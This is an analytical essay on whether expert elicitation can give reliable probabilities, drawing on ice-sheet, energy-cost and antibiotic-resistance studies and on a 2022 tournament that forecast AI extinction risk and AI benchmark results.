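Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, first asks whether a topic has any experts at all. For this purpose, an expert is someone whose knowledge supports informed predictions, and people can know a great deal about a subject without meeting that standard. Morgan considers it reasonable to ask climate scientists for probabilities about global temperature in the distant future, provided the analyst specifies what drives the warming. He is much less convinced that anyone can give useful answers about the distant future of the stock market or gross world product, because these depend on how people and societies behave.

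Rae and Alexander similarly distinguish predicting how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect temperature from predicting how governments will respond to climate change. They suggest that an expert's advantage could come from information that others lack, an understanding of cause and effect, or general skill at forecasting. Each of these is weakest when there is little relevant history and nobody understands the causal mechanisms well.

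Even favorable conditions may give experts only a small advantage. Rae and Alexander cite a study in which insurance underwriters judged mortality risks only slightly better than laypeople, although they regularly saw mortality data at work. Specialized knowledge can even do harm when past cases don't resemble the new one. Experts may then give narrower ranges than laypeople without being more accurate.

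Morgan's test is hard to apply to AI because the relevant knowledge is spread across several professions. An engineer who trains AI models may predict next year's benchmark scores well. But whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on what companies release, what criminals attempt and how governments react, and training models gives her no feedback on these.

Experts can still be scored on some subjects that depend on human behavior, because analysts can find related questions with known answers. The 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues analyzed include a panel on political violence with 16 experts and 21 of these seed questions, one on geopolitics with 9 experts and 16 seeds, and one on food prices after Brexit with 10 experts and 10 seeds. Scoring becomes much harder when the outcome is also decades away and has no past cases.

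### How the three kinds of AI question compare

The three kinds of AI question meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Short-run question | Risk-model parameter | Unprecedented-outcome question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable, sharply defined quantity | Yes | In principle, with a suitable trial | Definable, but with no answer in time |
| Experience with feedback | Some, and growing | Yes for ordinary attacks, little for AI-assisted ones | None with the outcome itself |
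| Seeds with the same mechanisms | Often, from earlier rounds | Partly | None known |
| Failure modes that analysts can list | Not needed for a total | Partly, and best in cybersecurity | No |
| Slow change | No, but errors show within months | No | No |

Short-run AI questions are the most similar to ordinary engineering questions. A forecaster can predict the total number of AI incidents in a database without listing every way AI can fail, because the total will include kinds of incidents nobody foresaw. A sudden change in AI capabilities or reporting habits can still make the forecast wrong, but the analyst will find out quickly.

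When answers arrive quickly, it is also easier to collect enough seed questions. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) considers an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. With five seed questions, she has a 24% chance of scoring better on calibration than a perfectly calibrated colleague, and with ten the chance falls to 14%.

The main weakness of short-run questions is their limited relevance to policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, judged by AI's performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that figure,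 but they think exam results are such weak evidence of AI's effects that the forecast hardly matters for policy. Question writers can often make a question more precise only by making it less relevant to policymakers, and a forecaster's score on it may then be a poor guide to their accuracy on the questions policymakers care about.

Experts who estimate risk-model parameters have experience with only part of the problem. Security specialists see many break-ins and learn how they happened, but Jackson and colleagues report that few people also understand AI systems well enough to estimate how much those systems help an attacker. In cybersecurity, analysts can start from the list of steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. No equivalent exists for loss of control over AI or for biological weapons. As attackers adopt AI in ways that are hard to see from outside, analysts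 will also find it harder to learn the baseline rate at which attacks succeed without AI, and may have to run trials with recruited participants.

Breaking the problem into steps also requires experts to judge how the steps are correlated. Suppose an attack has three steps and AI gives the attacker a 50% chance at each. The whole attack succeeds 12.5% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if a single AI capability decides all three. Jackson and colleagues expect AI capabilities to be correlated, but most current models assume independence. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45. Seed questions about single steps can't test how well an expert judges these correlations.

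Questions about unprecedented outcomes are hard even to define. A question can specify how many deaths count as a catastrophe, but the probability also depends on what people do to prevent one. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, generally assume that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this assumption usually overstates the danger. An alarming estimate may itself lead governments to act, and if the catastrophe then doesn't happen, that doesn't show the estimate was wrong.

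### Why a single small probability resists scoring

Suppose an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3%, and a critic thinks that is far too high. To test the claim, the critic needs independent, comparable cases in which the catastrophe could have happened. If the true chance is 3%, the probability of seeing no catastrophe in n cases is 0.97ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 99. The critic therefore needs 99 cases without a catastrophe to reject the claim at the usual 5% level. Rejecting a claim of 1% takes 299 such cases. In general, the required number is about three divided by the probability.

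Engineers can sometimes collect enough cases to verify a very low failure rate. Showing that a component fails less than once in a million hours would require about 340 years of failure-free operation on one machine, but only about four months on 1,000 identical machines. For the question of whether AI will cause human extinction this century, there is only one world to observe, and its successive years are not independent trials of the same system.

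In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy. Survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, because it is about 1.03 times as likely under that forecast as under the experts'. Nobody could score either forecast after an extinction.

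Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that track records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two people who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two people forecast different events. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of having the better score. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each would need to make about a trillion.

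That conclusion is too strong, since an organizer with hundreds of low-probability questions could detect the habit. The numbers are so large mainly because luck on ordinary events outweighs the small difference between the two forecasters. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out, and a rough calculation under the logarithmic rule puts the number needed at about 100,000. If the organizer picks only questions to which the cautious forecaster answers 1%, about 1,000 are enough. If she gives 1% to events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of 299 such events will happen, which is enough to reject her figure.

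To apply the result to AI, the organizer would still have to assume that accuracy on other rare events carries over. A forecaster who is accurate about rare floods and bankruptcies may be wrong about extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can't tell from any existing record.

They also argue that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters toward high answers. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who put 0% on an event that then happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has reason to report one near the top of that range. This isn't necessarily an exaggeration. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%. That is also the correct figure for comparing expected costs and benefits, although it hides how unsure she is.

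### Do unique events have reference classes?

Even if nobody can check an expert's record on extinction, she might still justify her estimate with a reference class, which is a group of similar past cases. Insurers, for example, estimate one driver's risk from data on drivers in the same city, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of data might change the estimate by around 20%.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, argues that even events that look unique belong to classes of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his discussion of whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had left by 2015, but analysts could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Tetlock makes the same argument about the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

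Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction from AI far more unusual than any of Tetlock's examples. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None helps determine whether anyone can build AI that far surpasses humans, or whether humans could control it.

Tetlock's argument works best when forecasters get answers often enough to learn which comparisons are useful. Someone who keeps choosing the wrong reference class for elections or treaties will score poorly and can change her approach. Forecasters can also learn this way on short-run AI questions and perhaps on some risk-model parameters. For AI extinction, two people can choose reference classes that give very different probabilities, and they will get no result that shows which choice was better.

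Analysts often break an unprecedented event into steps that do have precedents. Beard and colleagues describe models of a pandemic that starts with influenza research, which multiply the estimated chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the estimated chance that safety measures then fail to contain the virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby used this model, and so did Fouchier, but their estimates for the same risk differed by a factor of more than ten million. Agreeing on the steps doesn't help much when people interpret the history behind each step so differently.

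Some unprecedented events are easier to extrapolate to because smaller versions have already happened. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts much larger than any on record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this as an exception because it concerns a purely physical system. Beard and colleagues report that other researchers have made similar extrapolations for solar flares and deaths from biological attacks by assuming that large events follow the same statistical curve as small ones. For AI, it isn't clear what the small events would be, since a chatbot that gives bad legal advice is not a minor version of a system that escapes human control.

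Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard that might end civilization or humanity. They rated the methods behind these claims on rigor, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. They found no single best method, but recommended wider use of Delphi and related forms of structured elicitation. They also criticized researchers for still citing estimates from poorly executed studies when sounder ones exist. Their criteria favor methods that use the available evidence well, are open about uncertainty, and are credible. The criteria don't include proven accuracy, which could hardly be assessed because nobody has observed the outcomes. Their recommendation therefore supports using structured elicitation, but doesn't show that the resulting estimates are accurate.

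Combining more opinions doesn't solve the problem either. Rae and Alexander explain that averaging works best when the estimates fall on both sides of the truth, so that errors partly cancel. If everyone errs in the same direction, the average estimate is off by as much as you'd expect from an expert picked at random. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect this has happened with forecasts of AI extinction, because people who believe in AI's power are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They give reasons to expect a bias but don't measure it, and they deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk.

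### Do decisions need a number anyway?

Defenders of such estimates reply that people who refuse to state probabilities still rely on them. Beard and colleagues argue that people who want to reduce existential risks have to set priorities and trade one risk against another, which requires some way of comparing likelihoods. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster. On cost alone, the rule is worth adopting if the chance of the disaster is above 2%. A regulator who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower.

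This is a good reason to state assumptions openly, but it doesn't show that an expert panel can give a reliable estimate. The regulator only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 2%. If all credible estimates lie between 0.01% and 1%, more precision won't change her decision. If they range from 0.38% to 3%, the disagreement matters, and she has no scores for judging which experts to believe. She might also base her decision on reasons that don't depend on the probability, such as a legal duty or the chance to reverse the decision later.

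Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly political. They hold that a government should be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them, and that a forecaster's unexplained number doesn't provide that justification. Numbers may also communicate concern poorly. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that estimate about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic.

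Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification is reasonable, but it also applies to their own claims. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a judgment about how likely catastrophe is under different policies. One reader of the essay pointed out that if such probabilities are unreliable, they can't support this claim either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates. This is sensible when such policies exist, but there may not be one when the choice is between permitting and banning a particular system.

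The problem gets worse as the stakes rise. If the regulator values the loss at $1,000 trillion instead of $100 billion, the same $1 billion rule is worth adopting whenever the chance of disaster is above two in a million. Almost any expert's estimate would exceed that. To show that the true risk is lower, the regulator would need about 1.5 million comparable cases without a disaster.

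## How has elicitation fared on long-range climate and technology questions?

Researchers have used expert elicitation on several questions that are harder to check against data than a pump's failure rate, though not as hard as the chance of an AI catastrophe. They have asked glaciologists how much the ice sheets will raise the sea by 2300, energy specialists what solar power will cost in 2030, and public health experts how often bacteria will resist antibiotics in 2026. All of these quantities are measurable and have a history, but the answers take years or centuries to arrive, and the processes behind them may change in the meantime. These studies are therefore the nearest existing tests of whether experts who do well on seed questions also do well on distant targets.

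### The first ice-sheet study and the dispute over it

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are the most uncertain part of long-range sea-level projections. Computer models of them have to include features that nobody can fully observe, such as how slippery the rock beneath a glacier is, and satellites have watched the ice for only about 25 years. In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) collected estimates from glaciologists and weighted the experts with the Classical Model. One seed question asked for the average mass that Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps gained or lost per square meter in 2009–2010. The target questions ran to 2100 and 2200. Assuming about 3.5°C of warming, the weighted experts estimated that the ice sheets would add 29 cm to sea level between 2010 and 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84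 cm.

Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal reanalyzed the answers in 2015. To reflect how much the experts agreed, they fitted a curve through all the experts' answers for each quantile and called the result a consensus distribution. They also wrote that the original weights drew on the experts' ratings of their own expertise.

In their 2016 reply, Bamber and colleagues say that the questionnaire collected self-ratings but that the analysis ignored them. They add that de Vries and van de Wal never defined the "level of consensus" they wanted to preserve, and that their curve fitting is probably an indirect way of averaging quantiles, which tends to give badly calibrated ranges. If the glaciologists had split into camps with non-overlapping ranges, the analysts would normally have asked them why, but the analysts saw no such split.

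Bamber and colleagues also argue more broadly in their reply that even where nobody can check a model of the ice against measurements, "we can validate the experts who assess the uncertainties." They compare this to climate modeling, where researchers favor the models that best reproduce past Arctic temperatures.

Bamber and colleagues are right about the self-ratings and about averaging quantiles. But the seed questions validate experts only on ice that someone has already measured, and the critics' concern about disagreement is partly justified. The supplement to *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes a follow-on exercise in which nine experts considered 3°C of warming by 2100. Equal weighting gave a median of 58 cm and a 90% range of 24 to 112 cm. Performance weighting, which gave all the weight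 to two of the nine, lowered the median to 31 cm and the range to 7 to 72 cm. A coastal planner who saw only the performance-weighted figures would not know that the median for the whole panel was almost twice as high.

### The 2018 workshops

The 2019 paper reports a larger study, in which thirteen experts met in Washington and nine near London for two-day workshops with identical questions. The experts discussed the questions together but answered them privately. They considered two scenarios, one in which warming levels off at 2°C in 2100 and another in which it levels off at 5°C. For each ice sheet, they estimated snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and discharge of ice into the sea for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. On the second day the analysts showed them preliminary combined results, but few experts changed their answers.

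For 2°C of warming, Bamber and colleagues report a median ice-sheet contribution to sea-level rise of 26 cm by 2100, with a 90% range of 3 to 81 cm. For 5°C, the median is 51 cm and the range is 7 to 178 cm. The ranges widen rapidly after 2100. At 5°C, the median for 2200 is 130 cm, but the 95th percentile is 7.5 meters, rising to almost 10 meters for 2300.

Even these specialists did not always answer the same question. The analysts discarded the answers of two experts, one who had interpreted the three processes differently from the questionnaire and one who had misread the baseline. At the London workshop, they found that "discharge" was ambiguous. Some Antarctic ice rests on rock below sea level, and when that ice leaves, seawater fills part of the space it occupied, so only the remainder raises sea level. Four of the 22 experts had counted all of the ice. One of the four was heavily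 weighted, so the analysts corrected that expert's answers with ratios from an ice-sheet model. These misunderstandings arose in a field with settled definitions and units, so experts on AI are likely to have more trouble with terms such as "loss of control."

The analysts scored the remaining 20 experts on 16 seeds. Calibration scores ranged from about one in 70 million to 0.52, and only eight experts scored above 0.01. The usual procedure would have set the cut-off at 0.399 and kept two experts. Bamber and colleagues gave all eight some weight by setting it at 0.01, so that both workshops would contribute. On the seeds that set the weights, this combination had a calibration score of 0.63, compared with 0.13 for equal weighting of the whole panel, and was also more informative.

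The supplement gives enough detail to separate the effect of excluding experts from the effect of weighting the rest. The table shows the average contribution in centimeters at 5°C, before the analysts added the rate at which the ice sheets were already losing mass.

| Combination | 2100 | 2200 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 experts, equal weights | 86 | 298 | 447 |
| Eight experts above the cut-off, equal weights | 63 | 217 | 316 |
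| The same eight, performance weights | 59 | 189 | 287 |
| Best two experts, performance weights | 56 | 171 | 286 |

The first and last rows treat the melting processes as independent, and the middle rows use the experts' judgments of how the processes are related. This should have little effect on the averages but matters a great deal for the extremes. Most of the change comes from dropping the 12 experts who scored badly. For 2200, excluding them lowers the average by 81 cm, and weighting the other eight by their scores lowers it by another 28 cm. The case for the lower average therefore depends mainly on whether a poor score on the seed questions is a good reason to ignore an expert's view of 2200.

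Including more experts also makes the result more stable. When the analysts removed one expert or one seed question at a time, the combined distribution changed much less than the experts differed from one another. Removing three seed questions at a time is a harsher test, and it made experts' weights unstable in Cooke and colleagues' ice-sheet cross-validation.

### How the experts judged dependence

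The workshops also addressed correlations between steps. For example, the analysts asked each expert how likely Greenland's runoff was to exceed the expert's median estimate if its ice discharge did. They then asked the same question about the 95% quantiles. The second question matters because two glaciers may vary separately in ordinary years, when local weather drives them, but lose ice together under extreme warming.

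Nine variables give 36 pairs, too many to ask about, so the analysts selected ten pairs within ice sheets and three between them and treated the rest as having no direct connection. They asked about dependence only for 2100 at 5°C and applied the answers to every other date and temperature. Including these judgments raised the 95% quantile for 2300 at 5°C from 823 to 966 cm, again excluding the existing rate of loss.

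This is a workable way to elicit dependence, but the analysts had no check on the answers. The seed questions tested experts only on single quantities, so the weights were based on a skill that may be unrelated to judging dependence, and the extra 143 cm came from the dependence judgments.

### Can seeds about present ice test judgments about 2200?

Seed questions about existing glaciers can show which glaciologists are overconfident. That helps in judging their forecasts for 2050, when the processes affecting ice sheets will probably resemble those scientists are measuring now. But for 2200, the experts are extrapolating over 180 years from about 25 years of satellite data, to temperatures at which no one has observed an ice sheet.

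In a later paper on the same elicitation, *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) conclude that the movement of East Antarctic ice becomes important only in the 22nd century, and only with high warming. East Antarctica has almost no effect on the middle of the forecast but a large effect on its upper end. For 2200 at 5°C, its median contribution is 6 cm and its 95% quantile is 398 cm. This pattern already appears in 2100 at 5°C, when East Antarctica supplies about 9% of the average total but about 20% of the total in the worst tenth of outcomes.

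Seeds provide the least evidence of how well experts judge those worst outcomes, which are the ones planners care about most. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* similarly argues that analysts will struggle to calibrate experts on phenomena that no one has observed and scientists poorly understand. Evidence from earlier warm periods might supply some seeds, but analysts would have to reconstruct the true values, and specialists would probably know the reconstructions already.

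The experts' views also changed quickly. Bamber and colleagues warn that the 2012 and 2018 answers are not directly comparable, because the questions and temperatures differ. A rough comparison is still possible, because the 3.5°C used in 2012 lies halfway between the two temperatures used in 2018. The midpoint of the 2018 medians is about 31 cm, close to the 29 cm from 2012. The midpoint of the 95% quantiles is about 122 cm, up by nearly half from 84 cm in 2012.

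Bamber and colleagues attribute the change partly to new research on feedbacks, including the possibility that tall ice cliffs at the ocean's edge could collapse. They call this "negative learning" because the experts became less certain as they understood more. The change doesn't prove that the 2012 range was wrong, but if the earlier experts had not considered a mechanism, their answers to seed questions about Icelandic glaciers would not have revealed the omission.

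The American and European panels broadly agreed. Estimates from the best-scoring experts on each panel had medians of 118 and 142 cm for 2200 at 5°C, and 95% quantiles of 505 and 610 cm. Bamber and colleagues count this as evidence that the results are robust. The agreement suggests that the choice of panel made little difference, but both groups read the same research and could share its mistakes.

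### Energy costs: who was asked, and how

Energy technologies change faster than ice sheets, and their true costs become known within years. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of five technologies: nuclear power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, solar power, and carbon capture at coal plants. They measured each expert's confidence by dividing the gap between the 10% and 90% quantiles by the median, so a lower figure means more confidence. An expert whose median estimate is $100, with quantiles of $60 and $140, gets 0.8.

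Their main finding is that experts gave wider ranges in person than online or by mail. In a preprint of the study, the average difference was 33%, after adjusting for the technology and the type of expert. In the example above, the gap between the quantiles would grow from $80 to about $106. Most of the extra width came from lower best-case costs. Nemet and colleagues suggest that an interviewer can press experts to think about extremes, while a website can't. They also acknowledge that experts who agree to an interview may have been less certain to begin with. Only an experiment that assigns experts to a format could separate these explanations.

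The choice of experts mattered too. In the preprint, academics gave ranges about 12% wider than people in industry, and Europeans gave ranges about 12% narrower than Americans, though both differences varied by technology. Ranges for carbon capture were 63% wider than for solar power, plausibly because companies had built so few carbon capture plants.

The paper's preprint found that assuming more public spending on research had no overall effect on experts' confidence, but the published version concludes that it makes them less certain. Because the result changed, it probably depends on details of the data or the statistical model. The effect of interviewing experts in person appears in both versions, so it is easier to trust.

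Nemet and colleagues measured confidence rather than accuracy, because nobody yet knew what costs would be in 2030. A wide range could reflect sensible caution or ignorance. Judging whether the interviews improved the answers requires comparing those answers with actual costs.

### Energy costs: what happened

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares earlier forecasts from experts and from two simple statistical rules with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Wright's law assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. At 20%, three doublings cut the cost roughly in half. Moore's law, as the paper uses the term, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

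The simple rules produced ranges that contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and medians that were closer to it. But both sets of forecasts were too high for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies, markets and public attitudes changed the whole energy sector at once.

The experts therefore shared the same errors, which averaging could not remove and narrow ranges made worse. Meng and colleagues found that experts' 2030 forecasts for ten technologies still generally had narrower ranges than the statistical models' forecasts. If the 2019 pattern holds, the in-person interviews that Nemet and colleagues favor would help, because they extend the ranges toward lower costs, where actual costs turned out to be.

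However, the six technologies are not six independent tests. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a news item from an Italian climate research center involved in the work, the researchers caution that they studied one period and a group of related technologies. A change in climate policy can make solar panels, wind turbines and batteries cheaper at the same time, so an analyst who used their costs as separate seeds would overstate the evidence about each expert.

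Experts were again too cautious about progress in wind power. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, which looks ahead to 2050, lowers an earlier survey's cost expectations after five years of falling costs and suggests that wind may play a larger role than people had anticipated. More generally, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that retrospective reviews of expert forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with too many true values outside the stated ranges.

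Analysts can't always replace experts with a trend line, because Wright's law needs a production history, which a new technology lacks. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a compromise that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation has to be customized, then used data on past technologies to turn the ratings into rates of cost reduction. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, its projected ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because they ran the check after the costs were known, and wide ranges overlap the truth easily. The method is still sensible, because experts judge features they can examine today and the extrapolation is based on data.

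### Antibiotic resistance: experts against trend lines

Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, compared the Classical Model with statistical forecasts on a question closer to policy. In late 2016 they interviewed experts in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom by web conference, asking what share of samples of various bacteria would resist particular antibiotics in 2018, 2021 and 2026. Few long-range studies have seeds as similar to their targets as this one, whose ten seeds came from European surveillance programs, including the one that tracks most of the target rates.

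Most of the experts still did badly on the calibration test. Only one French, one Italian and two British experts passed at the 5% level, and no Spanish expert did. Performance weighting was better calibrated and more informative than equal weighting on all four panels' seed questions, but neither method produced a credible combined forecast for the Spanish panel. In the French and Italian panels, performance weighting gave all the weight to a single expert in each. Without the seed questions, the Spanish forecasts would have looked as trustworthy as the others.

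The choice of weights affected the medians less than in the ice-sheet study. In three-quarters of cases, the performance-weighted and equal-weighted medians differed by less than five percentage points. The ranges differed more, and the equal-weighted ones extended further toward large increases in resistance.

The experts and the statistical models disagreed most where the past was a poor guide. *Klebsiella pneumoniae* is a common cause of hospital infections. In Italy, the share of samples resistant to carbapenems, a class of last-line antibiotics, rose from 1.3% in 2009 to 26.7% in 2011. A model that continued this trend gave a 90% range of 98.7% to 99.9% for 2026, while one that assumed no trend gave a range of 1% to 99%. The experts expected resistance to level off or decline because hospitals would respond to the crisis, but they did not rule out further increases.

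If the models erred on *E. coli* in the United Kingdom, they erred in the opposite direction. Resistance to carbapenems had never exceeded 1%, and every model's 90% range stayed below 1%. The experts knew that doctors were prescribing more of these drugs and gave at least an even chance that resistance would pass 1% by 2026.

An older forecast shows why experts might have an advantage here. Other researchers had used data from 2001 to 2007 to project *E. coli* resistance to another class of antibiotics in 18 European countries, assuming each country's consumption stayed fixed. Colson and colleagues report that the actual rate in 2013 was lower than projected in 17 of the 18 countries, and below the 95% range in 11. Doctors who see resistance rising may prescribe less of the drug, which changes the trend. Trend projections have worked better for energy costs, because producing more of a technology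 tends to make it cheaper still.

Colson and colleagues claim only that experts have potential in this field, and they call for a comparison with the actual rates from 2018 onward. The first two target dates have now passed, so an analyst with the surveillance data could score the same experts on both seeds and targets. This would test unusually directly whether performance on the seeds carries over to the targets, in four countries and over periods of two and five years. The experts mentioned that resistance to one drug can lead doctors to use another and so raise resistance to that drug. The study still treated the rates as independent, which may understate the chance that several rise together.

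### Which errors recur, and which answers are known

Individual overconfidence appears in all three fields. The analyst can use seed questions to detect it in advance, then remove the worst performers or widen the combined range.

A harder problem is that one change can push many answers in the same direction. Policy and markets lowered the costs of several energy technologies together, and better control of antibiotics may explain why resistance fell short of projections in so many countries. The new research on ice cliffs may also have shifted glaciologists' opinions together, though no one yet knows whether it made them more accurate. Seed questions from before such a change won't show which experts will anticipate it, and if all of them miss it, changing their weights can't help.

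So far, true values are known only for the energy comparison's targets. That study compared experts with statistical models and did not test whether performance weighting beats equal weighting on questions the seeds did not cover. The ice-sheet study scored its experts, but its first target date is 2050. For now, the strongest evidence that seed scores help on distant questions would have to come from the antibiotic forecasts, whose targets are at most ten years ahead and closely resemble their seeds.

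## How well have experts done on AI questions that now have answers?

Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first in a series of surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, reported that the researchers expected AI to reach many milestones within ten years. The paper points out that the outcomes would be evidence of how reliable individual experts are. The milestones could therefore serve as seed questions.

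The paper also gives reasons to expect both good and bad predictions from experts. In a long-term study of politics, experts predicted outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolations, and AI might be even harder to predict because it depends on scientific breakthroughs. But long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been remarkably regular, as had AI's progress in game playing and computer vision, so experts who followed such trends might do well.

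### The 2022 tournament

The most informative check so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, helped run it. In an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*), he says that many earlier estimates came from individuals, such as the philosopher Toby Ord, and that people used very different definitions. Some who wrote about risks from AI meant human extinction, while others meant little more than annoyance. The organizers spent about six months writing definitions, including three pages on what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI.

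The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other fields. The superforecasters earned that name in Tetlock's earlier tournaments by being unusually accurate over a year or two on questions about elections, protests and the price of gold. Everyone estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction from several causes, for dates up to 2100, and also answered a random selection of shorter-run questions.

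The procedure resembled the IDEA protocol with extra rounds. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, again in mixed teams, and a last time after seeing other teams' forecasts. They wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

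These were the median probabilities for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts in the first two rows are specialists in AI and in nuclear weapons, and there were only about ten nuclear specialists. A catastrophe meant the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about eight for extinction from AI, but only about two for catastrophe from any cause.

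Months of discussion barely reduced the gap between participants' forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because they would not soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. This explanation fits the findings that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and that they overestimated how worried the others were.

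The format may have contributed too. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), recalled that teammates usually took more than a week to give feedback, by which time the original reasoning was forgotten except for some notes. Another wanted live calls because comment threads seemed too limited for such complicated questions.

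The experts' median also doesn't measure opinion in the AI field. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These figures are consistent with the selection bias that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect in forecasts of AI extinction.

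Even the answer format can greatly change estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of rare events. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had settled views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds had lowered only the experts' answers, and only by a factor of ten, their 3% for AI would have become 0.3%, slightly less than the superforecasters' estimate. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't yet know how to elicit very low probabilities, because most of the evidence on forecasting comes from questions whose true answers lie between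 20% and 80%.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the results. Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects; QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

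| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four tests, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The forecasts were due by October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One superforecaster later recalled that many of the others had suspected the recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

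A good forecaster can give 9% to something that then happens, since about one in eleven such events should happen. Four surprises look much worse, because if the questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But as with the energy costs, the results are not independent, because the rapid improvement of language models probably contributed to all four.

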